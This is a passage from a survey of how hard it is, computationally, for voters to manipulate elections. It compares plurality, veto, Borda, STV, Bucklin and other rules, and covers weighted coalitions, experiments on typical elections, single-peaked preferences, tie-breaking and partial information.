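For simplified Bucklin, where everyone who passes half at the same depth wins, even simpler ballots show that electing p alone is hard. Suppose nonmanipulators of weight 3 vote a > p > b, others of weight 3 vote b > p > a, and the manipulators again have a total weight of 6. If the manipulators rank p first, p has exactly half of the first places and passes half only when second places are counted. The manipulators must then keep a and b at 6 or fewer out of 12. Each starts with 3, so the manipulators have to split their second places evenly by weight between a and b. If a tie is enough, though, simplified Bucklin is easy with three candidates, because someone always passes half by the second place, and how the manipulators order a and b below p can't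 affect who has a majority of first places.

Fallback voting lets voters leave candidates off their ballots, which removes the difficulty. In the earlier election with four nonmanipulator ballots, if the nonmanipulators approve everybody and the manipulators approve only p, then p reaches 12 in the top two places while a and b stay on 9. So p wins outright whether the manipulators' weights are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 1 and 4. As with equal votes, if approving p alone doesn't elect p, nothing else will. Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that weighted fallback is easy to manipulate under both standards of success.

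### When one ballot is enough for everybody

Under plurality and fallback, all the manipulators can cast the same ballot, so only their combined weight matters. The same is true of the cup rule and Schulze's rule, which Conitzer and Walsh also list as easy to manipulate with weighted votes.

Under some other rules, when there are few candidates, any coalition that can succeed can do so with identical ballots. Conitzer and colleagues proved this for maximin with three candidates, where manipulation is easy because there are only six rankings to try. With four candidates, the manipulators may have to split between two ballots, and manipulating maximin becomes hard.

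The table compares these rules. In the column for equal votes, the number of candidates can grow. "Hard from 3" means that three candidates are enough for NP-hardness.

| Rule | Equal votes: elect p | Weighted votes: elect p | Weighted votes: stop a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy | easy |
| Fallback, cup, Schulze | easy | easy | easy |
| Veto | easy | hard from 3 | easy |
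| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | easy | hard from k + 1 | easy |
| Bucklin | easy | hard from 3 | easy |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | hard from 3 | hard from 3 |
| Borda | hard | hard from 3 | easy |
| Maximin | hard | hard from 4 | easy |
| STV | hard | hard from 3 | hard from 3 |

Conitzer and colleagues suggest comparing rules by the smallest number of candidates at which manipulation becomes computationally hard, and regard a rule as less manipulable if that number is lower. By this measure, veto is less manipulable than maximin with weighted votes, but when votes have equal weight, veto is easy to manipulate and maximin is hard.

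Conitzer and Walsh's table of results lists weighted veto as easy to manipulate with two candidates and hard with three, though the caption mistakenly refers to two and three manipulators. Three manipulators ranking three candidates can cast only 6³ = 216 combinations of ballots, which a computer can check immediately. When the number of candidates is fixed, manipulation can be hard only if the number of manipulators can grow.

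### Stopping a candidate

Destructive manipulation stays easy for all four rules. The coalition tries each candidate x other than the unwanted candidate h in turn, with every manipulator ranking x first and h last, as under Bucklin with equal votes.

Conitzer and colleagues proved that this method works for every rule with monotone scores. Weights add no difficulty because all the manipulators cast the same ballot. Faliszewski and colleagues also used the method for weighted Bucklin.

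Under veto, the coalition vetoes the candidate it wants to stop. In the example with weights 2, 2 and 8, the manipulators can't elect p, but they can keep a from winning. If all three veto a, a has 12 vetoes, p has 5 and b wins with none.

For STV and plurality with runoff, even preventing a candidate from winning can be hard. Conitzer and colleagues construct a three-candidate election in which candidate h is certain to win the final round if h reaches it. The coalition can stop h only by putting both rivals ahead of h in the first round, which requires dividing its weight evenly between them.

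Officials can also use the test for destructive manipulation to check whether a partial count has settled an election, meaning that no possible set of remaining votes could stop the current leader from winning. Under veto, k-approval or Bucklin, they can do this quickly even if the remaining votes have different weights.

### Small weights and large weights

Weighted veto is *weakly* hard to manipulate, meaning that the hardness depends on very large weights. With three candidates, the manipulators can use *dynamic programming*, a method that builds the answer from smaller cases. They go through their weights one at a time and keep a list of every possible total weight of vetoes against candidate *a* so far.

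For weights 2, 2 and 8 the list grows as follows:

- after the first weight: 0, 2
- after the second: 0, 2, 4
- after the third: 0, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12

If p has 5 vetoes, a and b must each get at least 5 of the coalition's 12, so a must get between 5 and 7. No number on the list is in that range. For weights 2, 4 and 6, the final list is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, and the coalition can give 6 to a.

The list never has more entries than the coalition's total weight plus one. A hundred manipulators with weights up to 1,000 have a total weight of at most 100,000, so the method takes about ten million steps, whereas trying every split would take 2¹⁰⁰. But if the weights have 30 digits, as few real elections do, the list can become far too long to write down.

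The method also relies on a small number of candidates, because with more rivals the coalition has to track several totals. If the number of candidates can grow, the problem can be hard even with small weights. Suppose p has B vetoes, each of q rivals has none, and the manipulators' weights add up to exactly qB. The manipulators have to form q groups that each add up to B. This is a version of bin packing, which is NP-complete even when all the numbers are small.

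With three candidates, manipulation can be hard only when the coalition's total weight is close to the amount it needs. Suppose a and b together need D more vetoes to draw level with p. If the coalition's total weight is less than D, it fails. If its total is at least D plus the weight of its heaviest member, it can succeed by having members veto a until a has enough vetoes, then having the rest veto b. This wastes at most part of one member's weight on a, so enough is left for b. The coalition has to look for a good split only when its total weight falls between these two limits.

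### Walsh's experiments

In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, Walsh (2009) studied how often hard cases come up in random veto elections with three candidates. Each of n nonmanipulators (n between 36 and 196) vetoed one candidate at random, and a coalition of t manipulators then tried to elect a chosen candidate. In the first experiment, the weights were random numbers up to 2⁸ = 256. Walsh tested 10,000 elections for each combination of settings and counted ties as successes for the manipulators.

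To find the manipulators' ballots, he turned each election into a number-partitioning problem. The algorithm has to divide the manipulators' weights into two groups that are as equal as possible. If a already has more vetoes than b, the difference goes into the list as one more number, as if an extra voter had vetoed a. The coalition can then succeed exactly when the difference between the two groups is at most

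(vetoes against a) + (vetoes against b) − 2 × (vetoes against p) + (total weight of the manipulators),

where the vetoes are those of the nonmanipulators. In the example with p on 5 and a total weight of 12, this limit is 0 + 0 − 10 + 12 = 2. The weights 2, 4 and 6 allow a difference of 0, but with 2, 2 and 8 the smallest difference is 4.

The chance of success rose smoothly with the size of the coalition and was close to

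1 − (2/3)e^(−t/√n).

With no manipulators, the chosen candidate wins a third of the time. With 100 nonmanipulators, the formula gives that candidate about a 75% chance of winning if there are ten manipulators and 97% if there are thirty. The curve stayed the same when Walsh raised the maximum weight from 2⁸ to 2¹⁶ or drew the weights from a normal distribution.

Walsh measured the difficulty of each election by the number of branches the partitioning algorithm explored before it found a successful split or proved that none existed. For this test he let the maximum weight grow with the coalition, up to 2ᵗ, because partitioning random numbers is hardest when they have about as many binary digits as there are numbers. The algorithm still explored barely more than one branch on average. The problem was easy even for coalitions of the size at which success was most uncertain.

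Walsh explains that random elections are rarely close enough to be hard. If p trails neither rival, p already wins, and if p trails only one, the coalition can put all its vetoes on that rival. If p trails both, the coalition's weight is usually well below or well above what it needs. Walsh estimates that the chance of a hard case shrinks roughly as 1/(√t × 2ᵗ). Trying every split takes about 2ᵗ steps, so hard cases would add little to the average time even with this crude method. He stresses that this is a heuristic argument, not a proof.

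He did find hard elections when he built them on purpose. In these "hung" elections, every nonmanipulator vetoes p, and the manipulators have exactly twice the nonmanipulators' total weight. The manipulators can succeed only by dividing their own weight exactly in half, much as in the NP-hardness proof. The search became much longer when the weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators. For 24 manipulators, the largest coalition in this experiment, weights that long go up to about 17 million.

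Walsh then let one nonmanipulator in a hung election veto a candidate at random. When that voter's weight was about as large as a manipulator's, manipulation became computationally easy again. In *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (2011), Walsh reports these results with similar experiments on STV and concludes that hard veto elections probably occur only when the votes are highly correlated. His veto experiments all used three candidates, so they don't show how often a weighted coalition would face a hard problem with many more candidates.

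## When NP-hardness protects little

Walsh found veto elections that were hard to manipulate only when he built them on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues had already called NP-hardness "only a weak guarantee", because it implies that infinitely many elections are hard to manipulate but not that most are. Even if a rule is NP-hard to manipulate in general, manipulation may be easy when there are few candidates, the coalition is slightly larger than it needs to be, votes are random, or voters' preferences follow a simple pattern.

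### Few candidates

As Conitzer and colleagues noted, a coalition with equal votes can try every combination of ballots when the number of candidates m is fixed. For t manipulators there are at most (t + 1)^(m!) combinations, which is polynomial in t. The argument works for Borda, maximin, ranked pairs and STV.

The bound is too high, because it allows any number of manipulators from 0 to t for each of the m! rankings, although these numbers have to add up to t. The exact count is the number of ways to distribute t identical ballots among m! rankings:

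| Candidates | Rankings | Combinations for 10 manipulators | Combinations for 100 manipulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3,003 | 97 million |
| 4 | 24 | 93 million | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 120 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁶⁴ |

A computer can check the 97 million combinations for three candidates, but not the 5 × 10²⁴ for four. Under rules where the manipulators lose nothing by ranking their preferred candidate p first, only (m − 1)! rankings matter, so the count for four candidates falls to 97 million. This helps a little, but for five candidates and a general rule, the count grows as the 119th power of t, which is polynomial but too fast for the search to be practical. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee that manipulation is feasible in practice, just as NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that it is infeasible.

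For particular rules there are much better methods. STV is NP-complete for a single manipulator, but Conitzer and colleagues give an algorithm for it that copes with a fair number of candidates. It simulates the elimination rounds and puts off each decision about the manipulator's ballot until the decision matters. In a round where her vote is still free, it does the following:

1. Find the candidate x who would drop out without her vote.
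2. If her vote can't save x, remove x and go on to the next round with her vote still free.
3. If her vote can save x, follow both possibilities. In one, x drops out and her vote stays free. In the other, she ranks x above everyone else still in the race, somebody else drops out, and her vote stays with x until x is eliminated.

The candidates who win at the end of some branch are exactly those she can elect.

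In the earlier STV example, six voters ranked p first, four voted a > b > p and four voted b > p > a. Ties for last place were broken by eliminating the candidate who came first in the alphabet. Without the fifteenth voter, a drops out. If she lets this happen, b has eight votes to p's six and wins. If she saves a, b drops out and p wins. She can therefore elect b or p but not a, and the algorithm needed two branches to establish this.

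Let T(k) be the largest number of steps the simulation can need with k candidates left and a free vote. When it splits, one branch continues with k − 1 candidates and a free vote. In the other, her vote is committed for at least one more round, so at most k − 2 candidates are left when it becomes free. This gives

T(k) ≤ T(k − 1) + T(k − 2) + 2,

which grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 for each additional candidate. With n voters, the running time is proportional to at most (m + n) × 1.62^m. The exponential factor is below 123 for ten candidates and about 15,000 for twenty. Conitzer and colleagues add that a single voter in a large election can rarely save anybody, so the simulation will usually split once at most.

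None of this helps when there are very many candidates. Faliszewski and Procaccia mention a search engine that combines other engines' results by treating the engines as voters and web pages as candidates. With a hundred candidates, the factor for STV is already about 8 × 10²⁰. Trying all combinations also fails when a coalition's votes have different weights.

### A slightly larger coalition

Zuckerman and colleagues studied fast algorithms that sometimes miss a winning set of ballots, and asked how much more voting power the coalition would need for the algorithm to succeed. For Borda, one more manipulator is enough.

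If a coalition can elect p, the greedy algorithm, which ranks the rivals from weakest to strongest, elects p once the coalition gains one more member whose vote weighs as much as its heaviest. When all votes have equal weight, the algorithm therefore finds either the size of the smallest successful coalition or that size plus one. In the earlier Borda election with five candidates, two manipulators could succeed, but the algorithm failed to find ballots that elected p. With a third manipulator, it brings p to 12 points and no rival above 10.

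The proof looks at the group of strong rivals whom the algorithm always puts in the last places. No other ballots could give this group fewer points in total, so the coalition can't push the group's average score any lower. If p can win at all, p must be able to beat that average. The long part of the proof shows that the scores within the group also stay close together, so that one more ballot lifts p above the highest of them. (Under veto with equal votes they end within one point of each other, and the algorithm needs no extra manipulator.)

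For maximin the bound is weaker, because the coalition may have to double, but the proof is short. Suppose that t manipulators with equally weighted votes can make p the sole winner. Let P and X be the maximin scores that p and a rival x get from the other voters. The t manipulators can raise p's score to at most P + t, and x's final score is at least X, because extra ballots never lower a maximin score. Since p wins alone, P + t > X.

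Suppose 2t manipulators all rank p first, with half listing the rivals in some fixed order and the other half in the reverse order. Every rival x gains exactly t votes in each contest with another rival and none against p, so x's final score is at most X + t. The final score of p is P + 2t, which is larger. The coalition can write these ballots without knowing anything about the other votes. Zuckerman and colleagues had a greedy algorithm with the same guarantee, and conjectured that a close variant might need only one and a half times the smallest coalition.

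Under plurality with runoff, the manipulators can choose the size of the error. For each rival g, the algorithm looks for the lightest group of manipulators that can vote g into the runoff, and has the other manipulators vote for p. It then checks whether p reaches the runoff and beats g there. Finding the lightest group is slow when the weights are large, so the algorithm rounds them. With an error of u, it succeeds whenever p could have won without extra manipulators of total weight u. The time bound is proportional to the heaviest weight divided by u + 1. If the heaviest manipulator has weight 1,000,000, accepting an error of 10,000 cuts the bound by a factor of about 10,000. When all votes have equal weight, the algorithm is fast even with no error.

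Xia and colleagues extended the idea to every positional scoring rule by translating manipulation into a scheduling problem. Their algorithm first lets each manipulator divide her vote among several rankings, which makes the problem easy, and then rounds the result to ordinary ballots. If the original coalition could succeed, the algorithm needs at most m − 2 extra manipulators, each with at most half the weight of the heaviest original member. With five candidates, that is at most three extra manipulators, a small addition in an election with thousands of voters. Xia and colleagues also constructed elections in which no method that rounds in this way can do better.

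Suppose the coalition's weight grows steadily. Below some threshold p can't win, and the Borda algorithm correctly reports failure. Once the weight passes the threshold by as much as the heaviest manipulator's weight, the algorithm finds winning ballots. It can be wrong only between these two points, a range Zuckerman and colleagues call the window of error. The elections in the hardness proof for Borda are built to lie in this window, since every rival has to receive exactly as many points as their gap allows. If the weight of real coalitions varies widely, few of them should fall inside it. Zuckerman and colleagues present this as an intuition and prove nothing about how often it happens.

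Experiments with equally weighted votes agree with the intuition. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* introduced two more greedy algorithms, based on packing and scheduling methods. These algorithms found the best possible manipulation in the vast majority of the random elections tested.

Ranked pairs is different, because even a rough estimate of the coalition size is NP-hard to compute. For Copeland, the idea of adding a manipulator breaks down, because an additional vote can hurt. Zuckerman and colleagues give this example with six voters:

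- p > a > b > c
- p > b > a > c
- c > p > a > b
- c > p > b > a
- a > b > c > p
- b > a > c > p

Here p beats a and b but loses to c, while a and b each beat c and tie with each other. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, p has 1 point, a and b have 0, and c has −1. A seventh voter can't change the result of any contest won by two votes, but she has to break the tie between a and b. The one she ranks higher then ties with p on points, so p no longer wins alone. The problem disappears if manipulators may abstain. The method can't be applied to STV, which has no scores, and Zuckerman and colleagues left STV for later work.

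### Typical elections

How often would a manipulator meet a hard case? Any answer needs a probability distribution over elections, and the choice is open to dispute.

In *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) defined *junta distributions*, which concentrate on hard elections, to avoid depending on one arbitrary model. They reasoned that an algorithm that usually succeeds on these elections should also succeed on more ordinary ones. For scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates and weighted votes, they proved that a greedy algorithm rarely fails under one such distribution. Its chance of failure shrinks at least as fast as one over a polynomial in the size of the election.

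*On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying*, by Gábor Erdélyi and three colleagues, raised two objections. They constructed a distribution of the same kind for SAT, the general version of the logic puzzle 3-SAT, and concluded that the definition's three core conditions seem too weak by themselves. They also noted that the result concerns how often an algorithm is correct, not how long a correct algorithm takes on average. If an algorithm is right in all but one election in a million, but solving that one takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the average time is still enormous.

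Other results compare the coalition's size with √n, where n is the number of other voters. Faliszewski and Procaccia explain that a coalition that grows more slowly than √n almost never has a way to elect a candidate who would otherwise lose. One that grows faster almost always succeeds by ranking p first and spreading its last places evenly over the rivals. In both cases, the manipulators have little to compute. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved this for scoring rules under fairly general assumptions about the votes, and Xia and Conitzer extended it to a large class of rules that includes STV, Copeland and ranked pairs. Coalitions of about √n members fall between the two cases, and Walsh's veto experiments found few hard elections for coalitions of that size.

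#### Two possible winners

Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate*, looked for an argument that would cover every rule and every distribution. Their algorithm has two steps:

1. Fill in the manipulators' ballots in any way and see who wins. Call this candidate w.
2. For each other candidate x in turn, have all the manipulators rank x first and w last. Stop as soon as somebody other than w wins.

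This algorithm finds every candidate the manipulators can elect, provided there are exactly two and the election is *weakly monotone*. Weak monotonicity means that if x can win at all, w doesn't win when every manipulator ranks x first and w last. So when the algorithm tries the second possible winner as x, w loses and x wins, since no other candidate can.

The veto elections with manipulators of weights 2, 2 and 8 and of weights 2, 4 and 6 show the effect of the first condition. In both, p has 5 vetoes from the other voters, and a and b have none. Candidate b wins if all three manipulators veto a, and a wins if they all veto b. With weights 2, 2 and 8, these are the only possible winners, so the algorithm has solved the problem. With weights 2, 4 and 6, the coalition can also elect p by splitting its vetoes evenly between a and b, but the algorithm stops after finding a and b.

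If both conditions hold in 60% of manipulable elections, the algorithm succeeds in at least 60% of them. So a rule whose winner can be computed quickly can be hard to manipulate in 99% of manipulable elections only if both conditions hold in at most 1% of them.

Weak monotonicity is difficult to give up. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that it is easy to design a rule that is always hard to manipulate, such as one that counts a ballot only if part of it encodes the solution to a difficult factoring problem. But such a ballot would no longer express support for anybody.

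The condition that only two candidates could win is more doubtful. Conitzer and Sandholm argue that candidates' scores tend to spread out in large electorates, so a few manipulators can rarely choose between the top two candidates, and far more rarely among the top three. Their simulations with common rules supported this, but Faliszewski and Procaccia note that the simulations used specific distributions and few candidates. The argument is also weaker for large coalitions, which can more easily make a third candidate win.

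#### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem with numbers

*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) proves a lower bound on how many elections are manipulable. It assumes *impartial culture*, under which every voter independently picks a ranking, with all rankings equally likely. One randomly chosen voter then replaces her ballot with another random ranking.

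Let ε measure how far the rule is from being trivial. It is the smallest fraction of elections whose result one would have to change to turn the rule into a dictatorship or into a rule that can elect only two candidates. With three candidates and n voters, the random replacement gives the voter a better result with probability at least

C × ε⁶ / n,

where C is a fixed but extremely small constant. If the rule is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to C′ × ε² / n with a more reasonable constant C′.

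The proof starts by assuming the opposite, that random false ballots almost never help. Then the voters' rankings of c can have little influence on whether a or b wins. Such a rule can be used to construct a method that compares each pair of candidates separately and almost never produces a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. A quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that any such method is close to a dictatorship or to a method that always puts the same candidate at the top or the bottom. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to a rule with only two possible winners.

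With three candidates, this has no consequences for computation, because a voter has only six rankings to try. In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved a similar theorem for neutral rules with four or more candidates. They also showed that the voter need not search all rankings. If she shuffles four neighbouring candidates on her ballot at random, she succeeds with probability at least ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴), as Friedgut and colleagues quote the bound. Isaksson and colleagues concluded that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely".

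Neutrality excludes many rules in actual use, such as any rule that breaks ties alphabetically. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the condition. They mention local elections in Philadelphia in which several candidates who couldn't take office were still on the ballot, which also makes a rule non-neutral. For any rule with at least three candidates, they showed that a random election is manipulable with probability at least

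ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

Here ε is the distance to the nearest rule that nobody can manipulate.

These bounds are polynomial but tiny. With 100 voters and 20 candidates, the bound for shuffling four neighbours is below 10⁻⁶¹, while there are only 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, so a voter would do better to try every ranking. Mossel and Rácz write that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them, so the true frequency may be much higher. The theorems show that manipulable elections don't become exponentially rare as elections grow, but they don't show that manipulation is easy in an election of realistic size.

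Friedgut and colleagues gave three reasons why the results up to that point left some hope for computational barriers. The first was that the results assumed neutrality, but Mossel and Rácz have since removed that assumption. The second is that the bound concerns a random voter, so perhaps only a few voters can find a successful ballot quickly. The third is that real votes are far from uniformly random, a point Xia and colleagues also make. Real electorates probably favour some candidates or split into opposing camps.

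Every result about typical elections needs some assumption about how votes are distributed. Friedgut and colleagues observe that, for any rule, one can choose a distribution that contains only elections nobody can manipulate. Worst-case hardness theorems have the advantage of needing no such assumption, so no survey of real preferences can refute them. But they rule out only fast algorithms that work in every election, and a voter just needs one that works in her own election.

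### Candidates on a line

Real preferences may also have a structure that makes manipulation easier. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be placed on a line so that every voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite on either side, as in the earlier median voter example. In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) studied weighted coalitions in electorates where everyone's ranking is single-peaked on the same known line. The manipulators' ballots must also be single-peaked on that line.

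Veto becomes easy to manipulate for any number of candidates when preferences are single-peaked. The last candidate on a single-peaked ballot is always at one end of the line, so with three or more candidates, those in the middle never receive a veto. Candidate p can therefore be a co-winner exactly when no nonmanipulator has vetoed p. The earlier hardness proof for veto needed each of p, a and b to be last on some ballot, which is impossible here because one of the three must be in the middle.

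Faliszewski and colleagues determined exactly which scoring rules with three candidates are hard to manipulate. If first place earns α points more than last place, and second place earns β more than last, manipulation is NP-complete when α > 2β > 0 and easy otherwise. Borda, with 2, 1 and 0 points, is easy because α = 2β, while a rule with 3, 1 and 0 points is hard.

If p is between a and b, any voter who doesn't rank p first must rank p second. When second place is worth at least half as much as first, each ballot gives p at least half as many points as it gives a and b together. So a and b can't both be ahead of p, and the manipulators can all put the stronger rival last. When second place is worth less than half as much as first, both rivals may be ahead of p, and the coalition may again have to divide its weight evenly between them.

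Borda with four candidates is hard to manipulate even in single-peaked electorates. Walsh showed in 2007 that the same is true of STV with three or more candidates.

Adding candidates can also make manipulation easier. Under 3-veto, each voter gives one point to all but three candidates. With unrestricted preferences, weighted manipulation of this rule is easy with three or four candidates and hard with five or more. In single-peaked electorates, it is hard only with exactly five.

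Suppose five candidates lie on a line in the order c, a, p, b, d, and each voter approves two neighbouring candidates. Nonmanipulators with a total weight of 3 approve c and a, and others with a total weight of 3 approve b and d. The manipulators have a total weight of 6. If they all approve p, p finishes on 6, but each of them must also approve a or b, p's only neighbours. Both rivals already have 3, so each can gain at most 3 more without beating p. Manipulators with weights 1, 2 and 3 can split evenly between a and b, but manipulators with weights 1, 1 and 4 can't.

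With a sixth candidate e at the right-hand end, each voter approves three neighbouring candidates. Every ballot that approves a or c now also approves p, so neither can finish ahead of p. Only the candidates to the right of p can beat it, and the manipulators can give them no approvals by all approving c, a and p. The coalition therefore no longer has to divide its weight. With seven or more candidates the problem is even easier, because every voter approves the middle candidate, and p can tie for first place only if every nonmanipulator approves p.

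Faliszewski and colleagues warn that a rule that is hard to manipulate with some number of candidates may not stay hard with more. Single-peaked preferences don't always make manipulation easier. The same paper describes an artificial rule that three manipulators with equally weighted votes can easily manipulate in general, but for which their problem becomes NP-complete when all ballots must be single-peaked.

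A referee asked why a single-peaked electorate wouldn't just elect the median voter's favourite, which removes the incentive to manipulate. Faliszewski and colleagues reply that the voting rule is usually fixed in advance and nobody can change it whenever preferences look single-peaked. They also concede that the model is extreme, because even when one issue dominates an election, a few voters will judge the candidates by something else, such as religion. The paper leaves open whether its fast algorithms extend to electorates that are only nearly single-peaked.

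## Missing information, random tie-breaking and modified rules

The fast algorithms for manipulating plurality, veto, k-approval and Bucklin assume that the manipulators know the rule, every other ballot and which of several tied candidates will win. Without that knowledge, manipulation can become NP-hard under k-approval and Bucklin, but it mostly stays easy under plurality and veto unless somebody changes the rule itself.

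### Drawing the winner at random

Many elections settle ties by lot, and in these a voter's ranking alone doesn't determine which outcome she should aim for. Suppose she prefers a to b and b to c, and can turn a certain win for b into an even chance between a and c. If she values a at 10 and c at 0, the gamble is worth 5 on average, so she should take it if she values b at 2 but let b win if she values b at 8. Obraztsova and colleagues therefore give the manipulator a numerical value for each candidate and let her maximise the average value of the tied candidates.

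When ties are broken at random, a single voter can find her best ballot in polynomial time under every scoring rule. She first ranks the candidates in reverse order of their scores from the other ballots, with the weakest at the top, because this keeps the winning score as low as possible. Call that score T. Her best ballot either makes one candidate the sole winner with more than T points or keeps the winning score at T. She can check the first possibility candidate by candidate. For the second, she starts with the candidates who reach T on her first ballot and considers the others in order, beginning with the one she values most. She adds a candidate to the tie if doing so raises the average value of the tied winners and she can bring that candidate to exactly T by swapping two candidates on her ballot.

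Conitzer and Walsh record that Bucklin also stays easy when chance picks among the tied candidates, while Copeland and maximin become NP-hard.

### Drawing a ballot at random

Another tie-breaking method draws one of the ballots at random and elects whichever tied candidate it ranks highest. In another paper titled *Ties Matter*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) asked whether one voter can give p at least a certain chance of winning under this method. Under plurality she still votes for p. Under veto she ranks p first and tries each rival in last place. Under k-approval she also has to approve k − 1 rivals, and p's chance now depends on which of them join the tie.

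For example, five voters have cast these ballots under 3-approval:

- a > p > b > c > d
- a > b > c > p > d
- b > c > d > p > a
- d > p > c > a > b
- p > d > a > b > c

Every candidate has 3 approvals from the first five voters. A sixth voter approves p and two rivals, and these three tie on 4. If the tie were broken uniformly at random, p would win with probability 1/3 whichever rivals she chose. If a randomly drawn ballot breaks the tie instead, she can raise that probability by choosing the right rivals. Each rival is ranked above p on exactly two of the first five ballots, but b and c are ranked above p on the same two. If she approves b and c, p wins on the other three ballots and on her own, with probability 4/6. If she approves a and d, the probability is only 2/6, because at least one of them is ranked above p on four ballots.

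She therefore needs a group of rivals who stand above p on as few different ballots as possible. If k is fixed, she can try every group. With 20 candidates and k = 3, there are only 171 groups. If k can grow with the number of candidates, the problem is NP-complete. Aziz and colleagues proved this by reduction from the problem of finding, for a given z, z sets whose union has fewer than z members. Such sets violate the condition in Hall's marriage theorem.

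Manipulating Bucklin becomes NP-complete for the same reason, in both the full and simplified versions. In the proof, p and many rivals are each one ballot short of a majority at the deciding depth, and the manipulator's ballot determines which of them join the tie.

Few voters would face this problem. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) notes that without a tie no single voter can change the outcome. Aziz and colleagues also ran about 420,000 random elections under Borda, where manipulation is also NP-hard if a randomly drawn ballot breaks ties. About 3% of the elections produced a tie. In 98.7% of those, the manipulator's best ballot was the same as it would have been if the winner were picked at random from the tied candidates, so the harder calculation mattered in roughly one election in 2,700. Ties are probably more common under k-approval, where scores take fewer values, but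 the experiments didn't test that rule.

Tie-breaking rules that don't use a lottery can make manipulation harder than either kind of lottery does. Obraztsova and colleagues constructed some that make Borda, maximin and Copeland hard to manipulate, even though the rules depend only on which candidates are tied. Plurality, and k-approval with a fixed k, stay easy under any such rule that a computer can apply quickly, because the voter has few ballots with different effects. The same reasoning covers veto, where the voter only chooses whom to rank last. If the tie-breaking rule can also depend on the ballots, even plurality can become hard, because the lower places on a ballot can then decide a tie.

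### Partly known ballots

A manipulator may know that another voter prefers a to b without knowing where that voter ranks c. *Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting*, by Dey, Misra and Narahari, describes this knowledge as a set of known comparisons for each nonmanipulator. A *completion* fills in the missing comparisons. The paper distinguishes three aims:

- **Weak manipulation:** the manipulators' ballots elect p in at least one completion.
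- **Opportunistic manipulation:** their ballots elect p in every completion where any ballots of theirs could.
- **Strong manipulation:** their ballots elect p in every completion.

Suppose three nonmanipulators vote under 2-approval. The first votes p > a > b > c, the second ranks a first, and the third votes b > c > p > a. The manipulator doesn't know whom the second voter ranks next. A tie counts as success.

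| Second voter's second choice | Points for p | a | b | c | Rivals the manipulator can approve along with p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | a, b or c |
| b | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | c |
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | b |

A lone manipulator can manipulate weakly, for instance by approving p and b. She can't manipulate opportunistically, because each of the three cases has a ballot that makes p win, but no single ballot works in all three. So she can't manipulate strongly either. Two manipulators can manipulate strongly if one approves p and a and the other approves p and b.

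The paper's results for the general problem are:

| Rule | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | easy | easy | easy |
| k-approval, fixed k ≥ 2 | hard | hard | easy |
| Bucklin | hard | hard | easy |
| Fallback | hard | easy | easy |
| Borda, maximin | hard | hard | easy for one manipulator, hard for more |

The "hard" entries for weak and opportunistic manipulation already apply to one manipulator, and only a few comparisons need to be missing from each ballot. For weak manipulation, four are enough under k-approval and sixteen under Bucklin. (Opportunistic manipulation is coNP-hard, not NP-hard, which means that the roles of "yes" and "no" are reversed. A fast algorithm for it would still prove that P equals NP.)

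Strong manipulation stays easy under k-approval because the manipulators can deal with each rival separately. For each rival, they complete every incomplete ballot in the way that helps that rival most against p, then add up the rival's largest possible lead. In the example, this lead is one point for each of a, b and c. The second voter can't rank both b and c second, but both leads count because no rival may overtake p in either case. The counting test uses these worst-case leads. With two manipulators, each rival can take one approval, three in total, and only two must be given out, so the manipulation succeeds. A single manipulator fails because one approval must be given out and no rival can take any. Under Bucklin, the worst case also depends on the depth, so the manipulators compute a limit for each rival at each depth.

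Weak manipulation is harder because one missing piece of information can affect several candidates at once. In the proof for Bucklin, each incomplete ballot does not specify whether a block of four candidates ranks above or below a group of p and three rivals. If the block ranks below, all four members of the group enter the top places. To win, p needs this to happen on a certain number of ballots, without any rival benefiting more than once. So p can win exactly when some of the sets of three rivals together include every rival exactly once, which is the same covering problem as in the hardness proof for Copeland.

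Dey and colleagues conclude that hardness "continues to be a valid obstruction to manipulation". Their proofs for weak manipulation give only limited support for this. In the Bucklin election, the manipulator can rank p first and harmless candidates next, whatever the missing comparisons are. It is computationally hard to determine whether p has any chance of winning, but a voter with nothing to lose can cast this ballot without knowing. In the proof for opportunistic manipulation, she has to put one of two dangerous rivals near the top, and which one she can safely put there depends on missing comparisons that more computing power wouldn't reveal.

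### Manipulating without risk

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, call a voter's dishonest ballot a *dominating manipulation* if it never leads to a worse winner than her honest ballot, whatever the unknown votes are, and sometimes leads to a better one. When she knows only part of each other voter's ranking, such a ballot is easy to find under plurality and veto but NP-hard to find under Borda, Copeland and maximin. The paper does not cover Bucklin.

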